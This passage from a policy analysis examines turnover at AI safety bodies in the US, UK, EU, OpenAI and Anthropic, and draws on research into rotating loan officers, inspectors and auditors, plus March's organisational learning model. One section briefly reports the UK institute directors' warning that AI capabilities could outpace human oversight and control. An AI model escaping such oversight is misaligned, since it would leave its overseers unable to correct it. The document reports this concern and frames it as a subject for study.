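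Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* that Trump ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". By 12 October CAISI had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists much the same duties as before, including voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

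### What work slipped

The centre stopped publishing safety research, which is the clearest documented change in its work. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. One of the last assessments on NIST's page covers GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June 2026. The halt therefore seems to have begun between mid-June and August, around the time Fall left.

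That timing makes the vacancy a plausible cause, but there are others. The centre had lost other staff and had a budget of only $10 million a year, and White House officials were taking more control. A permanent director might have insisted on publishing, or might have accepted an instruction to stop. These explanations would be easier to separate if the centre disclosed which evaluations it had finished since June and who had decided not to release them.

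The centre may also have kept testing models after it stopped publishing, and shared the results privately with developers and other agencies. CNA reported in October that the centre still had a role in the administration's plan for testing models before deployment. For people outside the government, though, the effect is similar to a halt in testing, because they can no longer judge whether the tests are any good.

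### The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute also dates from 2023. It began as a government taskforce chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, and directed by Ollie Ilott, a civil servant. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, replacing the word "Safety" a few months before the United States did. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

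Several of its leaders have moved to other AI posts in government. Ilott later became a director general, one of the most senior grades in the civil service. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August 2026 that he would lead an AI Taskforce in the new Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet. Henry de Zoete joined the institute after advising Prime Minister Rishi Sunak on AI, and by November 2026 he was one of its two directors, alongside Nate Burnikell.

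Jade Leung was the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced in September that she would leave both full-time jobs at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

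The institute lost Leung's full-time leadership of its technical work but kept access to her knowledge. As vice-chair she can explain past technical decisions to whoever runs the testing, and as an adviser to the taskforce she works with Ilott's team. A list of departures would record the loss but not this continued access. Her move also opened two vacancies, because she had held two jobs. The Cabinet Office promised a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" but named no new chief technology officer.

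These changes followed Andy Burnham becoming prime minister in July 2026. The change of government had a clearer effect on who advises the prime minister than on who runs the institute's tests. Burnham's government reorganised the offices above the institute, which led directly to Ilott's new job. There is less reason to attribute Leung's move to Burnham, because the government gave a personal reason for it, kept her in two advisory roles and praised her work. No public evidence suggests that Burnham removed either of the institute's directors or chose them himself.

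The directors soon had considerable access to Burnham. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), written on 29 November and published the next day, briefed him on the growing risks of AI. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quoted their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They also thought AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though this was highly uncertain.

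The letter's publication brought the institute more attention but didn't change its legal status, and it remains a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, offered its expertise to other countries and gave it work on international standards. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

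The British case complicates the American worry about bringing testers closer to the head of government. In the United States, that closeness coincided with a halt in publication, but in Britain it led to an alarming assessment being published. Burnham agreed with the directors' warning, however, so their letter is a weak test of the institute's independence. A stronger test would be an assessment that contradicted government policy and still became public.

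### The European Union's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created its AI Office by a decision in January 2024 and placed it in the digital policy department. Lucilla Sioli, a long-serving Commission official, became its first head. The office helps enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, including its rules for developers of general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

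The AI Act defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission rather than a separate agency, and the Commission holds the power to fine developers. The Commission could not abandon its duties under the Act without new legislation, but it could give the office a new head or divide the work differently between its departments.

A new head of the EU's AI Office inherits duties and deadlines set by the AI Act, while the Commerce Secretary can rewrite the duties of whoever leads the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A vacancy of the same length could therefore do more damage at the American centre, although the AI Office is too new for anyone to have observed the difference.

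### OpenAI's board committee

The membership of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has changed more than its leadership. When OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, it had nine members. Four were directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and chief executive Sam Altman. The other five were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security, so six of the nine, including Altman, worked for OpenAI. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, became the tenth member in June.

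This design also exposed the committee to turnover inside the company. Two of the five employee members, Aleksander Madry and John Schulman, changed jobs within about three months of the committee's creation.

In September 2024 OpenAI reduced the committee to four directors, none of them employees: Zico Kolter as chair, D'Angelo, Seligman and Nakasone. Three of the four had served on the earlier version, so the members kept some knowledge of its first review. An OpenAI employee's resignation no longer removes a member, though it can remove someone the members rely on for information.

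Kolter was still chair two years later, when Christiano joined in September 2026. The longest of the five completed tenures dated in the table of OpenAI's safety posts was about 20 months, although Christiano had led alignment research there for about four years. The comparison is not quite fair, because chairing a committee takes fewer hours than running a safety team, and Kolter, who is also a professor, has less reason to move on. Still, he has outlasted several of the executives who report to the committee, and may be the person best placed to notice when the company drops an earlier commitment.

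Christiano's appointment added a member to the committee without replacing its chair. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also became a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls. He can hear its directors discuss business and safety together and bring what he learns to the committee. The foundation's announcement gave no term length for either role.

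### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust is the only one of these bodies with a short fixed term. Trustees serve for one year, and the existing trustees elect their successors. Anthropic chose the first five itself and announced them in September 2023:

- Neil Buddy Shah, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and became the trust's chair
- Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND
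- Kanika Bahl, the head of the development charity Evidence Action
- Zach Robinson, who led the US branch of the charity Effective Ventures
- Paul Christiano, then at the Alignment Research Center

Two of the five left within eight months of the announcement. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to lead safety work at the US AI Safety Institute. At least seven people have served, counting Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, who joined in June 2025, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, who joined in January 2026.

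Both men who left early had, or were about to take, other work that could conflict with overseeing Anthropic, so neither departure suggests that the company forced out a critic. Christiano has now served at Anthropic's trust, the American centre and OpenAI's committee, three of the five bodies described here. Because so few qualified people are available, filling a vacancy at one body can create a vacancy at another.

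Because trustees elect their successors, Anthropic's executives can't wait for a critical trustee's term to expire and then appoint someone friendlier. The same rule lets the trustees keep choosing people who think as they do. A one-year term also gives a trustee little security, because colleagues can decline to renew it. Turnover depends on how often the trustees re-elect one another, which can't be inferred from the length of the term alone.

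### Appointment rules and legal footing

The table lists each body's rules. "None published" means neither the body nor its parent has announced a specific rule, though general employment or company law may still apply.

| Body | Who appoints the head or members | Term | Removal rule | Heads since founding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | Commerce Department | None | No special protection | At least three, including an acting director; four with Burns |
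| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | None published | None published | At least three directors, two of them serving together |
| EU AI Office | European Commission | None in its founding decision | The Commission's general staff rules | At least one |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | OpenAI's board; since 2025, the foundation's board | None published | None published | Two chairs |
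| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees, after Anthropic chose the first five | One year | None published | At least one chair; at least seven trustees |

The head of an office created by departmental decision has no protected term, because the department can change or abolish the post. Lutnick could rename the US centre, share its management with the White House and replace its chosen director without asking Congress. British ministers could reorganise AISI in much the same way. A new government can also move the office's work elsewhere and leave the head with only a title, without finding fault with them or dismissing them.

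Companies' oversight bodies depend on different documents. OpenAI's committee belongs to the foundation's board, but terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in 2025 limit the board's ability to weaken the committee. Anthropic's trust rests on the company's own governing documents. Its trustees may be protected from the chief executive, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

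### Proposals to put the US centre into law

Members of Congress have proposed establishing the American centre in law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for making it a permanent unit of NIST, MeriTalk reported. In February, a bipartisan group of four senators introduced *S. 3952* (2026), a bill on AI standards.

The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), a draft from June, is the most detailed text on the director's position. It would require the Commerce Secretary to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST and, acting through NIST's director, to appoint the center's head. The draft sets no term for that person and no grounds for removal. When an American statute doesn't address removal, the official who appoints someone can generally remove them, so a future director would have no more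 protection than Burns had.

The draft would give the Secretary three months from the law's enactment to appoint the first director, but it sets no deadline for filling later vacancies and doesn't name anyone to serve as acting director in the meantime. If the three-month limit had applied to the vacancy that Fall left, it would have expired in October 2026. The draft's standard of competence is also loose, requiring only that the director have suitable experience and be qualified to provide "advice and leadership".

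The draft would do more for the centre than for its director. The Secretary could no longer close the centre or drop its main duties without a change in the law. The draft authorises $20 million a year, twice the present budget, although Congress would still have to provide the money. It would also let the centre hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, which could help it compete with developers for staff. The Secretary would have to report any shortage of skilled people to Congress each year, so lawmakers would not have to rely on the press to learn of one.

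Even this protection would be temporary, because the section of law creating the centre would expire five years after enactment. Obernolte wanted a permanent unit. A director appointed at the three-month deadline could serve at most four years and nine months unless Congress renewed the law. Companies and politicians who disliked the centre's findings could also use the expiry date to let it lapse without removing anybody.

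The draft would guarantee the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy and let them send recommendations directly to the National Security Council. These provisions could have made the informal reporting arrangement of late 2026 less necessary, but they wouldn't have prohibited it. The centre would still have no power to regulate.

Under the draft, the director "may" release an evaluation but would not have to. Information from a developer would stay confidential unless the developer agreed to disclose it. The choice of director would matter a great deal, because a cautious one could lawfully publish nothing. The draft would not have required the centre to release the reports that Congress began asking about in August.

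## What time in post does to an overseer's judgement

Records of who held which safety post show how long people served, but not whether their judgement improved or declined with time. Measuring that requires many overseers doing the same job, and outcomes that later show whether they were right. Banks, inspection agencies and audit firms offer both, but studies of them disagree about whether replacing overseers regularly helps, partly because a successor can check some kinds of work much more easily than others.

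### Loan officers who expect a successor

Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010), in *Information and incentives inside the firm*, studied a large multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized businesses in Argentina. A typical loan officer looked after about ten firms. She recommended how much to lend to each one and rated its risk of default every month, so she was grading loans she had helped to make. She could choose a rating of 1 (the safest), 2 or 3, while firms already in default automatically received a 4 or 5.

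The bank recommended that no officer keep the same firm for more than three years. An officer nearing three years with a firm had a 58% chance of losing it within the next three months. The timing depended on when she had taken on the firm, not on how the firm was doing, so both she and the researchers could predict it.

In a 2008 draft paper, Hertzberg and colleagues followed 100 officers and 1,248 firms. They compared each rating with the ratings other banks gave the same firm in the same month, and checked whether the firm defaulted within a year. At the end of an officer's first year with her firms, those she rated 2 were about 20 percentage points more likely to default than those she rated 1, after allowing for the other banks' ratings. By the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than those rated 1. By the end of the third year, the gap was 28 points.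 The officers had been giving weak firms good ratings, and they downgraded those firms as rotation approached.

Two checks support this interpretation. Some officers who expected to be rotated kept their firms, and their ratings had improved just as much beforehand, so the improvement must have come from expecting a successor rather than from having one. The bank also had computer-generated ratings for each firm, which officers could not adjust. The accuracy of these ratings did not change as rotation approached, so the firms had probably not become easier to judge.

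Hertzberg and colleagues explain the officers' behaviour with a model of what the bank infers from a bad loan. A skilled officer arranges a sound loan with probability *p*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *p*. If the loan is bad, a skilled officer notices with probability *q*, and an unskilled one with probability 1 − *q*. Both *p* and *q* are above one half. The bank starts out thinking that she is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled. If she reports a bad loan, the bank's estimate of the chance that she is skilled becomes:

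(1 − *p*)*q* ÷ [(1 − *p*)*q* + *p*(1 − *q*)]

This is below one half whenever *p* is greater than *q*. Having made a bad loan then counts against her more than spotting it counts for her, so she has a reason to keep quiet.

Some invented numbers show how a successor changes this. Suppose *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.75, the loan's prospects never change, and the bank expects officers to report what they find. Reporting the bad loan lowers the bank's estimate of the officer from 50% to 43%. If nobody will ever replace her, silence raises it to about 52%, so she stays silent.

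Now suppose a successor is about to take over and has an even chance of finding the problem. She has no reason to hide it, because she did not make the loan and will get credit for noticing. If she finds it, the bank concludes that the first officer both made a bad loan and missed the warning signs, and its estimate of the first officer falls to 8%. If she finds nothing, the estimate rises to 62%. Staying silent now gives the first officer 35% on average, which is worse than the 43% from reporting, so she reports the problem while she still has the job.

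Rotation can therefore improve an overseer's reports before the handover, but only shortly before it. Until a successor is about to arrive, a loan officer has reason to delay reporting that a firm is struggling. In the second year the firm might still recover, and the bank would then never learn that the loan had been in trouble.

The officers' careers fit the model. Those who downgraded a firm in the third year went on to manage about 15% fewer firms. The damage was greater when a successor exposed the problem instead, by a factor of two to four in one passage of the draft and four to five in another. Downgrading a firm in the first six months did not harm an officer's career. Officers in the oldest quarter, those over 38, did not change their ratings as rotation approached, probably because their reputations were already secure.

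The study covers one bank with one rule, so it cannot show whether two years would have worked better than three, or what officers would have done without a rule. Hertzberg and colleagues also point out that with faster rotation, the bank would lose what officers knew about their borrowers, and officers would have less reason to learn it.

### Work that a successor cannot check

*Costs of Job Rotation* (Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri, 2020) reports that rotation did harm at an Indian bank that also moved its loan officers after about three years. The study covered 43,771 one-year loans that 44 officers made to farmers between 2005 and 2012. The farmers had no financial accounts and filed no tax returns, so officers had to rely on soft information, meaning impressions that nobody else can verify, such as whether a farmer was honest or had relatives who would help in a bad year. In Argentina,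 officers also had hard information, such as financial statements, which a successor could read for herself.

Since every loan lasted 12 months, an officer could tell which ones would fall due after she had moved on. Loans from the last six months of her expected time at a branch were 10% more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18% for the last three months and 22% for the last month. "Default" here often meant late payment. Borrowers missed the due date on 63% of all loans, but only 27% went unpaid long enough to count as non-performing.

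Bhowal and colleagues attribute the extra defaults to lower effort. When a loan went bad after a handover, the bank could not tell whether the first officer had chosen the borrower poorly or the second had failed to pursue the payment. Neither could get clear credit or blame, so both had less reason to work hard.

Bhowal and colleagues tested whether loans did worse because the handover itself destroyed useful knowledge. They looked at loans that an officer had expected to hand over but kept because she stayed longer than planned. These loans also did worse than others. Reduced effort can explain this, but lost knowledge can't, because no handover had taken place.

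One result from India agrees with the Argentine study. Bank officers became less likely to lend to people who had defaulted before as their time at a branch ran out. The bank kept records of past defaults, so a successor could easily have pointed to such a loan. The two studies suggest that overseers who are about to leave become more careful about whatever a successor can check and less careful about everything else.

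### Inspectors who return to the same site

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical-device plants. According to DOTmed (2017), the data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 product recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years.

An investigator's findings from her first visit to a plant were a good guide to whether its products would later be recalled, but her findings from return visits were much less reliable. George Ball told Outsourcing-Pharma, in *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017), that the risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the investigator concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* put the increase at 21% with the same investigator's second visit and 57% after a third.

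There are two plausible explanations. The investigator may look less carefully at a place she knows. The plant may also relax once its managers know what she looks for. Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* quotes co-author Enno Siemsen giving this second explanation. Sending someone new would help in either case.

There is much less evidence on long relationships than on short ones. An online appendix by Ball and colleagues lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits, but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. The study also relies on the FDA's ordinary assignments rather than an experiment. If the agency tended to send the same person back to plants with unresolved problems, those plants would have had more recalls regardless of who inspected them. DOTmed reported that rotating investigators could prevent 100 recalls a year, or 20%, but that projection holds only if the repeat visits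 caused the extra recalls.

Factory auditors also recorded fewer violations at suppliers their team had visited before, according to *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016), which studied audits of whether suppliers follow a code of conduct. The researchers' 2021 summary of the work describes nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Less experienced and less trained teams also recorded fewer violations, as did teams paid by the supplier instead of the buyer.

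A count of violations is a weaker measure than a recall, because fewer violations on a second visit might mean either that the auditors had become lenient or that the factory had fixed what they found the first time. Ball criticised earlier inspection research on these grounds and preferred recalls because they are "hard to manipulate". But repairs would not explain the results for training and experience, and the simplest explanation for those is that better auditors notice more.

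### Audit partners in China and the United States

An audit partner is the senior accountant who leads the audit of a company's accounts. Chinese and US law both require audit firms to change the partner periodically but let the firm keep the client.

*Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) uses unusually direct evidence from China, the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Corrections were more frequent in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The first-year increase suggests that new partners notice problems their predecessors had missed or tolerated. The last-year increase resembles the Argentine loan officers' late downgrades, since a partner who knows that a colleague will soon review her work has a reason to put it in order.

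The size of the effect is less clear. Accounting and Business (2018), a trade magazine, reported that auditors changed the accounts in three-quarters of cases immediately before or after a rotation. Without the equivalent figure for other years, that number can't show how much of this was due to rotation.

Later research from China, highlighted by CUHK Business School, raises doubts about whether rotation works as intended when the outgoing and incoming auditors are closely connected. A successor who is a friend of her predecessor, or owes him a favour, may prefer not to embarrass him. Chinese partners could also return to a client after two years away. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation?* reports that the old partner was more likely to return when the client had faced larger corrections just before the two years ended. Partners who came back tended to treat their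 former clients more favourably. A client might therefore face a strict newcomer only until the old partner could return.

The largest American study, Gipper, Hail and Leuz's *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (2021), found little benefit from changing audit partners. They obtained confidential data from the regulator that inspects US audit firms, and their 2017 working paper covers 3,333 companies and 3,852 partner changes between 2008 and 2014. About 62% of these changes happened because the partner had reached the legal limit of five years.

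The researchers examined several measures of quality, including errors in the accounts, the regulator's own findings, and accruals, the accounting estimates that managers can most easily manipulate. None of these got worse during a partner's five years or better after a change of partner. The tests could detect a yearly shift in accruals of less than a tenth of a percentage point of the company's assets, so the researchers are unlikely to have missed a large effect. The one exception was that companies announced more corrections to previously published accounts in the two years after a rotation. New partners may have been finding old mistakes, but new mistakes did not become less common under them.

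Audit hours also rose in a new partner's first year, while the client's fee fell, possibly because the client used the change to renegotiate. The audit firm absorbed the difference, then gradually recovered it as hours fell and fees rose over the following years. The median audit took about 6,530 hours and cost about $1.35 million, and the lead partner spent 293 hours on it. At larger clients, the pattern of hours suggests that the incoming partner shadowed the outgoing one during the outgoing partner's final year. The new partner's hours then did not jump after the change. This preparation may be one reason audit quality did not change.

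A smaller study by Huan Kuang and colleagues found similar results, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020). They searched 1.3 million company filings and identified 171 partner changes that the five-year limit forced. Audit quality did not decline as partners approached the limit or improve under their successors. If anything, serious errors were somewhat more likely in the first year or two after a change, although the researchers urged caution because such errors are rare.

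These results only partly contradict the Chinese ones. US auditors face lawsuits, active investors and regular inspections, so a new partner may find less to correct. The American studies also lack a comparison group of partners who could stay indefinitely. If the five-year limit keeps partners careful throughout, their work would look equally good in every year even though the limit was useful. Earlier researchers in various countries found that forced rotation improved audits, harmed them or made no difference, so the net effect probably depends on the setting.

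Gipper and colleagues also found that some partners left an audit before their five years were up, with no ordinary explanation such as retirement or promotion. In the year before they left, their clients were more likely to have errors in their accounts, and inspectors were more likely to find fault with the audit. At least some firms seem to have replaced partners because the work was poor. Anyone comparing short and long tenures without knowing this could easily conclude that turnover had caused the problems.

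### Skill, familiarity and a stake in past decisions

"Tenure" combines at least three things that grow with time and affect judgement in different ways.

| What grows | What it depends on | Effect on judgement | Does a new person reset it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Training and years of similar work | Notices more | Only if the successor is less experienced |
| Familiarity with one client | Time or visits with that client | Knows where to look, but may stop looking hard | Yes |
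| Stake in past decisions | Decisions the overseer would have to admit were wrong | Reluctant to report problems | Yes |

The study of factory auditors gives the clearest reason to separate skill from familiarity. Trained and experienced teams recorded more violations, while teams returning to the same factory recorded fewer. These results suggest that an auditor with ten years of experience at many factories would be better at finding violations than one who spent the same ten years at a single factory.

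Familiarity has both benefits and drawbacks. New audit partners needed more hours to do the same work, which is a fair measure of how much their predecessors had known about the client. But the medical-device inspectors' findings became less useful when they returned to a plant, even though they should have known it better by then.

Familiarity is harder to separate from a stake in past decisions, because both begin when an overseer first deals with a client, but timing helps. Argentine loan officers knew their borrowers better in the third year than in the second, yet their ratings became more honest. Too much familiarity can't explain that. Growing skill can't either, because it would have produced a steady improvement without the slump in the second year. The difference in the third year was the risk that somebody else would expose their earlier decisions. The bias was also stronger among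 officers who had increased their lending the most, and so had more decisions to defend.

The inspection studies don't distinguish between two reasons an investigator may go easy on a plant she approved last year. She may like the managers, or finding a serious fault now might suggest that she missed it then. A researcher could learn more by comparing investigators whose previous report was favourable with those whose previous report was harsh, since only the first group would embarrass themselves by finding an old problem.

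Each effect has a different remedy. Training improves skill without moving anyone. A second opinion from someone who took no part in the original decision addresses the first overseer's stake in it, even if that overseer stays in post. Familiarity is the clearest reason to replace the overseer, which is most expensive when the client is complicated.

### What carries over to AI safety leaders

The five OpenAI safety tenures with known start and end dates averaged just over 12 months. The Argentine officers' ratings were still informative after a year, and American audits showed no decline after five years. Going by time in post alone, most of OpenAI's safety leaders left before their judgement would have deteriorated. These studies therefore give little reason to replace such people more often.

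Kuang and colleagues' tentative finding about errors after a change of partner suggests the opposite, since a safety leader who stays for a year is a newcomer throughout. Audit firms made up for a new partner's inexperience with extra hours and, at large clients, months of shadowing. An AI developer that releases models every few months may not have the extra hours, and a successor chosen after the predecessor has left cannot shadow them.

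But for AI overseers, the number of decisions made may be a better measure than years in post. An overseer's stake in past decisions should grow with their number, and the loan officers who had lent the most were the most biased. An audit partner signs off a client's accounts once a year, or five times in a full term. A safety leader who judges a major model every three months would make as many decisions in 15 months. Many of those decisions would also stay relevant, because developers reuse safeguards from one model to the next. Admitting that a safeguard was inadequate in March could cast doubt on every model released with it since.

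Detailed knowledge of one model soon loses its value as new models replace it, but a safety leader keeps working with the same engineers, executives and test methods. The complacency that the inspection studies suggest could therefore develop even though the models keep changing. Skill may also go out of date faster than in auditing, since a leader who has mastered one generation of tests may have to learn another within the year.

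Rotation has bigger drawbacks when an overseer has only one employer to oversee. When the Argentine bank took a firm away from an officer, it gave her others, so it kept her skill. A developer has only one head of preparedness, who may well leave the company after giving up the post. That removes their stake in past decisions, but the developer also loses their skill and their knowledge of the company. The developer could get some of the benefit while losing less by moving reviewers between biological, cyber and other risks, although each would need to learn a new subject.

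Government testers are much closer to the FDA's investigators than anyone inside a developer is, so the finding that inspectors become less reliable on repeat visits applies more directly to them. The American and British institutes test models from several developers, so they could assign a different lead tester to each company's next model without losing any staff. But a small institute may have only one person who understands a particular kind of risk.

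A safety leader also draws her salary from the company whose models she judges. Factory auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit. Replacing the safety leader doesn't solve this problem, because the same company pays her successor.

The lack of a settled standard is the biggest obstacle to applying the Argentine result. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is partly subjective, unlike establishing whether a loan has defaulted. A successor may think her predecessor accepted too much risk, but if no harm followed, she can show only that she would have decided differently. A safety leader is therefore closer to the Indian loan officers, whose impressions nobody could verify. Such a leader may have less reason to take care over a judgement whose consequences will appear after she has left, when others can share the blame.

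Some of a safety leader's work is easier to check than a loan, however. If the developer keeps its test records and a copy of the model, a successor can run the same tests, whereas a loan officer can't interview a borrower as he was two years ago. The prospect of a successor should therefore discourage a safety leader from skipping a test, misreporting a result or letting a commitment lapse. It should do much less to improve her judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is often the harder part of the job.

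The mechanism also depends on conditions that AI developers often fail to meet. The loan officers knew roughly when a successor might arrive, but most changes in OpenAI's safety posts followed no published schedule. Where the company closed a safety team, there was no successor to review the old decisions. A successor must also be free to report what she finds. The Argentine bank wanted accurate ratings because bad loans cost it money. At a developer, the executives who receive the report may have approved the release themselves and may also have chosen the successor.

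A predecessor at an AI developer also faces weaker consequences than one at the bank. Nearly all the loan officers stayed at the bank throughout the study, so it could give a discredited officer fewer firms. A developer has no similar way to penalize someone who has already left for a competitor. Heads of safety are also senior, and the loan officers with the most secure reputations did not respond to the threat of exposure.

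A developer can create the threat of exposure without replacing anyone. Hertzberg and colleagues suggested that a bank could rotate officers at random, because the possibility of a successor was enough to change behaviour. Similarly, an AI developer could have an independent reviewer reassess a few randomly chosen past approvals each year, with the safety leader knowing that any approval might be picked. This is an extrapolation from one bank, and it would work only for decisions whose evidence the developer had kept. But it would address the leader's stake in past decisions while keeping a skilled person in the job.

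## How turnover and inertia change what an organisation knows

Much of what an AI developer knows about its models is in test procedures, launch checklists and habits that new staff pick up from colleagues. A safety leader may realise that a test is out of date while others keep relying on it. Replacing her or her colleagues can improve or damage this shared knowledge, depending on how beliefs pass between people and procedures. The organisation theorist James March simulated this process on a computer.

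### March's model of organisational learning

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) models reality as a list of statements, each true or false with equal probability. For each statement, a member of the organisation believes it is true, believes it is false, or has no opinion. The organisation also has a "code", the official beliefs in its procedures, norms and rules. At the start, the code is blank and the members' beliefs are random.

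Nobody in the model observes reality directly. In each period, beliefs change in two ways:

- **Individuals learn from the code.** Where the code contradicts a person's belief or fills a gap in it, she adopts the code's position with probability *p*₁, the socialisation rate. Where the code is blank, she keeps her own view.
- **The code changes to match better-informed individuals.** These are the people who are right about more statements than the code is. If most of them disagree with the code about a statement, the code stays the same with probability (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ and otherwise adopts their view. Here *k* is the number of better-informed people who disagree with the code minus the number who agree, and *p*₂ is how readily the code changes.

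March then added turnover and a changing world. Each person leaves with probability *p*₃ in each period, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes her place. Each statement switches between true and false with probability *p*₄. His simulations used 30 statements and 50 people, and he averaged the results of 80 runs.

As a smaller example, suppose an organisation of five people has three true statements to learn. The third is that the company's standard test underestimates what its model can do. The code is right about the first two statements and wrong about the third. Ana and Ben are right about all three, while their three colleagues share the code's mistake.

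Let *p*₂ be 0.5. Ana and Ben both disagree with the code, so *k* is 2, and the mistake stays in the code with probability 0.5², or 25%. Ana and Ben are also learning from the code in the same period. If *p*₁ is 0.9, there is an 81% chance that both adopt the mistake. The chance that both adopt it and it also stays in the code is 0.25 × 0.81, or about 20%. The organisation could then never correct the mistake, because everyone would agree with it.

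If Ana and Ben learn slowly, with *p*₁ at 0.1, the chance of this happening in the first period is only 0.25%. If the process continues until the code is right or nobody disagrees with it, the two chances rise to 22% and 0.8%. In March's full simulation, too, organisations ended up knowing more when their members were slow to adopt the official view, especially if the code changed quickly in response to them.

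Now suppose the code was corrected in time, and both it and all five people are right about all three statements. The company then builds a new kind of model, which makes the second statement false. The code and all five people are now right about only two. Nobody is better informed than the code, so neither the code nor anyone's beliefs change, however long they all stay.

A newcomer can break this deadlock. She has only a one in 27 chance of arriving with three correct beliefs, but a one in three chance of being right about the statement that changed. She may then learn the other two from the code before she gives up her own correct belief. Her beliefs would then be more accurate than the code, and the code could change to match them.

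### Why moderate turnover helps and heavy turnover doesn't

March tested this in a world where each of 30 statements had a 2% chance of switching in each period. Without turnover, the code became more accurate for a while, then deteriorated until it was no better than guessing. When a tenth of the staff left in each period, it stayed moderately accurate. At that rate, a person stays for ten periods on average, and about six statements switch in that time.

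The newcomers in the model know less than the people they replace. They still help because they disagree with the code and are occasionally right, while most of what long-serving staff know is already in it.

The average member's knowledge also fell sharply as turnover rose, because new arrivals had had little time to learn. Moderate turnover improved the organisation's code when people adopted it quickly. When they adopted it slowly, more turnover made the code worse, since the organisation already had plenty of disagreement and was losing people before it could learn from them.

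If the whole staff changed in every period, the organisation would lose what people had learned, and the average person would be right about only ten of the 30 statements. Only about one newcomer in 50 would be right about more than 15. Once the code was right about 15, a 50-person organisation would usually have at most one person whose beliefs could improve it.

March also found that an organisation could preserve disagreement without replacing anyone. At the same average socialisation rate, a mix of fast and slow learners produced more knowledge than a uniform group. A developer might therefore protect a few people who doubt the official view instead of hiring newcomers. But the slow learners contributed most of the improvement while the fast learners gained most from it, so few people have a reason to learn slowly.

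The most comfortable position in a changing world is a secure job in an organisation where other people are replaced. March expected people to seek security for themselves and restrict it for others.

The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact figures. *Replicating agent-based models: Revisiting March's exploration–exploitation study* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) found that March's published description did not fully match the program that produced his results. But *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which added more realistic features to the simulation, also found that a low level of turnover helped, and that it offset the harm from rapid socialisation.

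### What the model leaves out

The model has no hierarchy among its 50 people, and its organisational code changes only in response to those whose beliefs are more accurate than the code. A real organisation has no sure way to tell who is right, and the people who write its rules may be senior rather than well informed. Replacing a head of safety is like replacing one of the 50, unless she can rewrite the code herself. The simulation has no equivalent of a chief executive who can overrule everyone else.

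March's model also leaves out people hiding what they know. An evaluator who thinks a safeguard is weak may keep quiet a week before launch, and a successor under the same pressure may do the same. This omission may cause the model to understate the value of turnover, since the prospect of a successor led the Argentine loan officers to report problems they already knew about.

The value of turnover also depends on who is hired. Newcomers in March's model have random beliefs, and he warned that turnover would be much less useful if organisations hired people whose beliefs were already close to the code. In the small case above, if every applicant had trained on the same mistaken test, the chance of hiring someone who knew better would fall from one in three to almost nothing. AI developers and government institutes hire many of the same people. Someone hired from a competitor can correct beliefs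 that differ between the two companies, but is less likely to notice a mistake that the whole field shares.

### Structural inertia

In March's model, an organisation stops improving because everyone has come to agree. But organisations may also fail to change even when staff can see that something is wrong. In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman explained this with their theory of structural inertia.

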